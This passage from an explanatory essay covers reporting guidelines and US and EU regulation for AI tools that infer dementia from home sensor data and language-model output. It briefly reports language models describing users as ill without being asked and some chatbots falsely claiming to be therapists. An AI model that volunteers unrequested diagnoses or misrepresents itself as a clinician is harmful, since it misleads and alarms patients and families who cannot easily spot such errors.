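*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) best fits the box's main accuracy study. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* distinguishes STARD-AI from TRIPOD+AI, which suits models that estimate a risk or predict an outcome. Validating the box could require both guidelines if it gives a probability as well as a flag. The TRIPOD+AI group did not consider language models when it wrote its guideline, but it expects many of the principles to apply to them.

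*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) fills that gap. The team asks researchers to report which data they used to develop the prompts and, for models that a company controls, the date they ran them. Those details would have resolved several of the doubts about earlier experiments. The team plans to update the guideline regularly.

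*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which replaces a 2019 version, separates the quality of a model's development from the risk of bias in its testing. A badly developed model can still be tested well, and the test would then reliably show that the model doesn't work. The questions about testing include whether the assessors made their diagnoses without knowing the data given to the model, and whether information leaked from the training set into the test set.

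Vasey (2022) describes DECIDE-AI as a guideline, agreed by 151 experts, for early, small-scale evaluation in live care. Two more guidelines cover the large trial that follows. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* explains that SPIRIT-AI is for the trial's plan and CONSORT-AI is for its results, including how people worked with the system and where it went wrong.

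Researchers often leave out items listed in these guidelines. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers*, a July 2026 review, found eight studies. None published its prompts in full, and only one referred to a guideline for language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* checked 23 studies against TRIPOD-LLM and found that they often omitted details of prompting and rarely shared code.

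Following the reporting guidelines in full would still leave the hardest decisions open. A team can report a sensitivity of 55% perfectly, but whether that is good enough for a screen depends on the harm of missed cases and false alarms, and on what the practice can offer afterwards. The guidelines also don't establish when an updated model counts as a new test. According to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*, the DECIDE-AI experts were divided about changing a system during its evaluation. They also left whether people can interpret the output out of the guidelines, because a system may be clinically valuable even if they can't.

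### Do these demands delay useful tools?

A fair objection to this procedure is that it would take years. Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 75% of dementia cases worldwide are undiagnosed, so waiting could leave many people undiagnosed for longer. By the time a team has recruited 4,900 people, the language model it planned to test may be several generations old. Gallifant and colleagues acknowledge that these models develop faster than journals and regulators can respond, and *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* warns that rapid progress may also make STARD-AI outdated.

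The objection applies most strongly to a procedure that starts again with every model. Most of the time and money goes into recording people's lives and diagnosing them, and the resulting data can be reused. Once a team has a few thousand logs with reliable diagnoses, it can test a new model in days. The field lacks such a collection, and building one would speed up progress more than relaxing the standards would.

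The team can also rule out a poor model early by comparing it with age alone or with a questionnaire completed by a relative. This comparison needs far fewer people than the full study, and if the model does clearly worse, the team can stop before recruiting the other 4,000.

The number of undiagnosed people is a weaker reason to rush than it seems. Yu and colleagues note that underdiagnosis is greatest in low- and middle-income countries, where specialists and scans are also scarce. A screen that flags almost five healthy people for every person with dementia could make those already waiting wait longer. Where the difficulty is finding people who need help, a short questionnaire is already available and did better than the wristbands in *RADAR-AD*.

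Less ambitious uses need less evidence. If the woman's doctor receives only a list of changes to ask about, with no flag or probability, the team mainly has to show that the list is accurate and that doctors use it sensibly. The large trial becomes necessary when someone proposes to install boxes in the homes of people with no complaint and tell some of them they may have dementia.

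## What regulators require

Whether the law requires any of this testing depends mainly on what the maker intends the product to do. In the United States, software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease is generally a medical device, while software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices there, applies this test to each function of a product, so a maker can have very different obligations for two functions that use the same four weeks of recordings.

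Suppose the company behind the woman's living-room box adds a sleep sensor under her mattress and sells three versions (the outputs are invented):

| Version | Output | Who receives it | Likely status in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellness app | "You slept 40 minutes less per night than last month." | The woman | Wellness product, no FDA review |
| Chatbot | "This pattern may suggest dementia." | Her daughter | Medical device |
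| Risk score | "Probability of dementia: 17%" | Her doctor | Medical device, because it analyses sensor data |

The FDA revised both relevant guidance documents in January 2026. Guidance describes the agency's current thinking and does not bind companies, which can take another approach if it satisfies the law.

### The wellness app

FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that make only wellness claims. The agency does not intend to check whether such products are devices or meet the rules for devices. Tracking sleep trends is an acceptable claim, and a sensor under a mattress does not pierce the skin or expose anyone to radiation. An app may also compare a user's sleep with their own baseline.

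The company can therefore sell the app without first running a trial or getting permission. Under the policy, FDA asks for validation only when a product reports values that mimic clinical ones, such as blood pressure. FDA states that coverage by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective, so buyers shouldn't take a lack of objections as approval.

The app leaves this category if its advertising, interface or functions present it as screening for a disease or refer to a diagnostic threshold. It can tell the woman that seeing a professional could be helpful when a figure falls outside the usual range without leaving the category. But that notice can't name a disease, describe the figure as abnormal or become a continuing alert for managing a condition.

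The FDA's rules on naming diseases are not entirely clear. One passage excludes sensor products that refer to specific diseases, but one example of an acceptable claim is that software that tracks sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". The difference seems to be that the software is presented as promoting healthy habits, not as detecting anxiety.

Adding a language model makes it harder to stay within these limits. An ordinary app displays only sentences that the company has written, but a language model composes new ones and may describe a user as ill without being asked to, as the models in the audit did. If the sleep app did the same, its output could contradict the wellness purpose on its label. The company would have to test for such statements and block them.

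### The chatbot

US law exempts some software that helps people make medical decisions. To qualify, according to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), it must meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns or signals from a system that takes measurements of the body.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
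3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The chatbot fails the third criterion because its user is the woman's daughter. The FDA says software that supports or provides recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Arguing that "may suggest dementia" is information rather than a recommendation would not help the company much, because the general definition of a device covers products intended for diagnosis, whoever uses them.

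Careful wording is unlikely to change the result. The FDA discussed this in an August 2026 paper on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the agency regards directing someone to act as a matter of degree. An output can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without words such as "should" or "consider". Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) notes that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive. The FDA may also treat errors in products for patients as more serious, because patients are less able to spot them.

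The FDA would put the chatbot in one of three device classes, for low, moderate or high risk. Companies usually bring moderate-risk devices to market through the 510(k) process by showing that the new product is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold. If nothing comparable exists, a company can ask the FDA to classify a new type of device through the De Novo process. A chatbot that infers dementia from home activities would probably need De Novo or a stricter review, with its own evidence of safety and effectiveness.

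### The risk score for doctors

A doctor could receive a dementia risk score without FDA review if the score used different data. The agency says it will not enforce device rules for some software that gives clinicians a single recommendation, provided only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that predicts the risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. By analogy, a dementia score based on age, a memory test and a relative's questionnaire might qualify.

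Adding the sensor log would probably end the exemption, because of the first criterion. FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal. A series of readings from a continuous glucose monitor is therefore a pattern, whereas a single laboratory glucose result is medical information. Even five successive intervals between heartbeats count as a pattern. Software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of people coughing or reciting sentences is also a device, so software that detects dementia from the sound of a voice would presumably be one too.

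In one example, however, software that takes a lung patient's age and average daily steps, then lists follow-up options for the doctor to consider, is not a device if the doctor can review how it works. The patient in this example already has a diagnosis, whereas the dementia score would suggest a new one. Still, a company could use the example to argue that a few averages are not a pattern. The FDA describes a continuum between a single measurement and continuous ones.

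This could encourage companies to oversimplify the data. Averages can lose useful information, as the smartphone study suggested, so a product built on them might be easier to exempt but worse at finding illness. Turning the log into sentences for a language model probably doesn't avoid the first criterion, because software still has to analyse the signals to write them. The guidance has no example of this, however.

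The second criterion is also a problem, because it requires well-understood and accepted sources to support the information's relevance to a patient's care. A memory test easily meets this standard, but a month of radar and depth-camera data does not, because the studies are small and inconsistent. The FDA applies the same reasoning to the heart-risk score, which loses its exemption if it adds genetic data with no established relevance.

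For the fourth criterion, the agency recommends that the maker describe the inputs, the data behind the method and the results of validation studies in plain language. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for each patient. In the lung example, it reports how many days have no step count. A language model's written reason for the 17% would not be enough, because such reasons can include causes that no sensor recorded. FDA also warns that urgent decisions increase automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion.

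### What evidence the FDA may ask for

The FDA has no specific guidance on how to test medical devices that use generative AI. On January 7, 2026, it withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The revised decision-support guidance still refers companies to a document with the same title as the withdrawn guidance, from an international forum of regulators.

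FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is the best indication of how regulation may develop, though it is neither policy nor draft policy. It suggests judging risk on two scales: how far a function directs or takes action, and how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output. A heart-risk score is an example of information that doesn't direct anyone to act, so a dementia score for doctors might start low on the first scale. Telling a family to seek urgent care would rank higher.

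The amount of testing would depend on the risk. The proposed approach resembles the way doctors qualify, with standard tests first and then assessment in more realistic conditions. Innolitics lists ten elements of the standard tests, and several match weaknesses found in the experiments on illness and behaviour:

| Proposed test | Relevance to a dementia screen |
|---|---|
| Calibration and uncertainty | False confidence would count as a safety failure |
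| Repeated runs and reworded questions | The same log should not produce a different answer each time |
| Results for subgroups | Education, dialect and accent can affect speech-based screens |
| Recognising when to escalate | Sending too many people for urgent care would count as a fault, as would sending too few |

Clinical testing could then range from running the system on old records, or silently during care, to a prospective study with patients. The FDA suggests that not every product would need a prospective study. The agency would evaluate the finished product, not the underlying language model alone, so it would not be enough for a company to show that its supplier's model passes medical exams.

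The most disputed idea is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly supports this, arguing that a study before launch tests one version on one group of people, while monitoring can catch later failures. This is a good argument for products whose mistakes soon become obvious. But a missed case of dementia might not be noticed for years, so monitoring would reveal it only if someone also assessed people the product had judged not to have it.

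Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested similar exchanges before but has been reluctant to make them. The agency received more than 500 comments on the paper. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could take months or years. After a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, the FDA took several years to issue the main guidance.

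### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from the intended purpose, which it takes from the maker's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. An app that only describes sleep for general wellbeing falls outside it. Rule 11 of the regulation sets the class of software that informs medical decisions:

| Possible result of a decision based on the software | Class |
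|---|---|
| Death or irreversible decline in health | III |
| Serious decline in health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less serious | IIa |

The chatbot and the risk score would both be at least class IIa if their maker intended them to inform a diagnosis. Unlike American law, the regulation doesn't exempt software whose reasoning a doctor can review, so even a score based on a memory test and a questionnaire would normally be a medical device. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the maker's evidence before the product goes on sale. That evidence must include a clinical evaluation, which for a dementia screen has to show that the output is related to dementia and accurate in the intended patients.

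The EU's AI Act adds duties for makers of high-risk AI systems, which include AI medical devices that a notified body has to assess. Both products would fall into this group. Their makers will have to manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of their data, keep logs, enable human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security. The original law applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028. Under either date, the duties do not yet apply in December 2026, but the Medical Device Regulation does.

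### A general chatbot that disclaims diagnosis

Instead of using any of the three products, the daughter could paste the log into a general chatbot whose maker says it is not for diagnosis, and get the same sentence about dementia. According to MedTech Dive, commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. The sentence could therefore make the box company's chatbot a medical device while the general chatbot stays outside device regulation.

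One reason to treat general chatbots differently is that people use them for so many purposes that their makers can't run a clinical study for each one. Similarly, a medical textbook doesn't become a medical device when a reader uses it to diagnose a relative.

The counterargument is that health use is common and easy to foresee. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, the researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of people who used language models had used one for mental health. Agnew added that some chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a charity for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that chatbots need more oversight whether or not companies market them for health.

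The comparison with a textbook is weaker when a company builds a feature for connecting medical records and wearables, as OpenAI has done with ChatGPT. Users have good reason to think that interpreting their health data is one of the product's purposes. A disclaimer is some evidence of what the maker intends, but under its wellness policy the FDA also considers advertising, screens and functions. As Covington points out, the August paper does not explain which generative AI functions are devices.

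### Products with authorisation

By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that none of them was a generative AI device. If so, no language model has FDA authorisation to infer dementia or depression from behaviour data.

In December 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. Its maker calls it the first cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* says the app is intended to give insulin instructions based on a treatment plan from the patient's clinician. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and the language model only handles the conversation. The language model does not infer an illness, and its limited role may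 be why the FDA does not count UpDoc as a generative AI device.

Some generative AI products that interpret sensor data have reached people without regulatory authorisation. In 2024, Dexcom gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that analyses users' data and makes personal wellness recommendations. The company said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA.

Mondaq reported that none of the more than 1,200 AI devices authorised by November 2025 was for a mental health condition. An FDA pilot called TEMPO now lets selected companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Its product treats illness rather than detecting it, but the FDA could use the data to learn how such products perform outside a trial.

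Many companies avoid unclear FDA requirements by building administrative tools or software that follows established guidelines. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device makers, told MedTech Dive that companies are waiting for the FDA to clarify what it will require because none really wants to go first.
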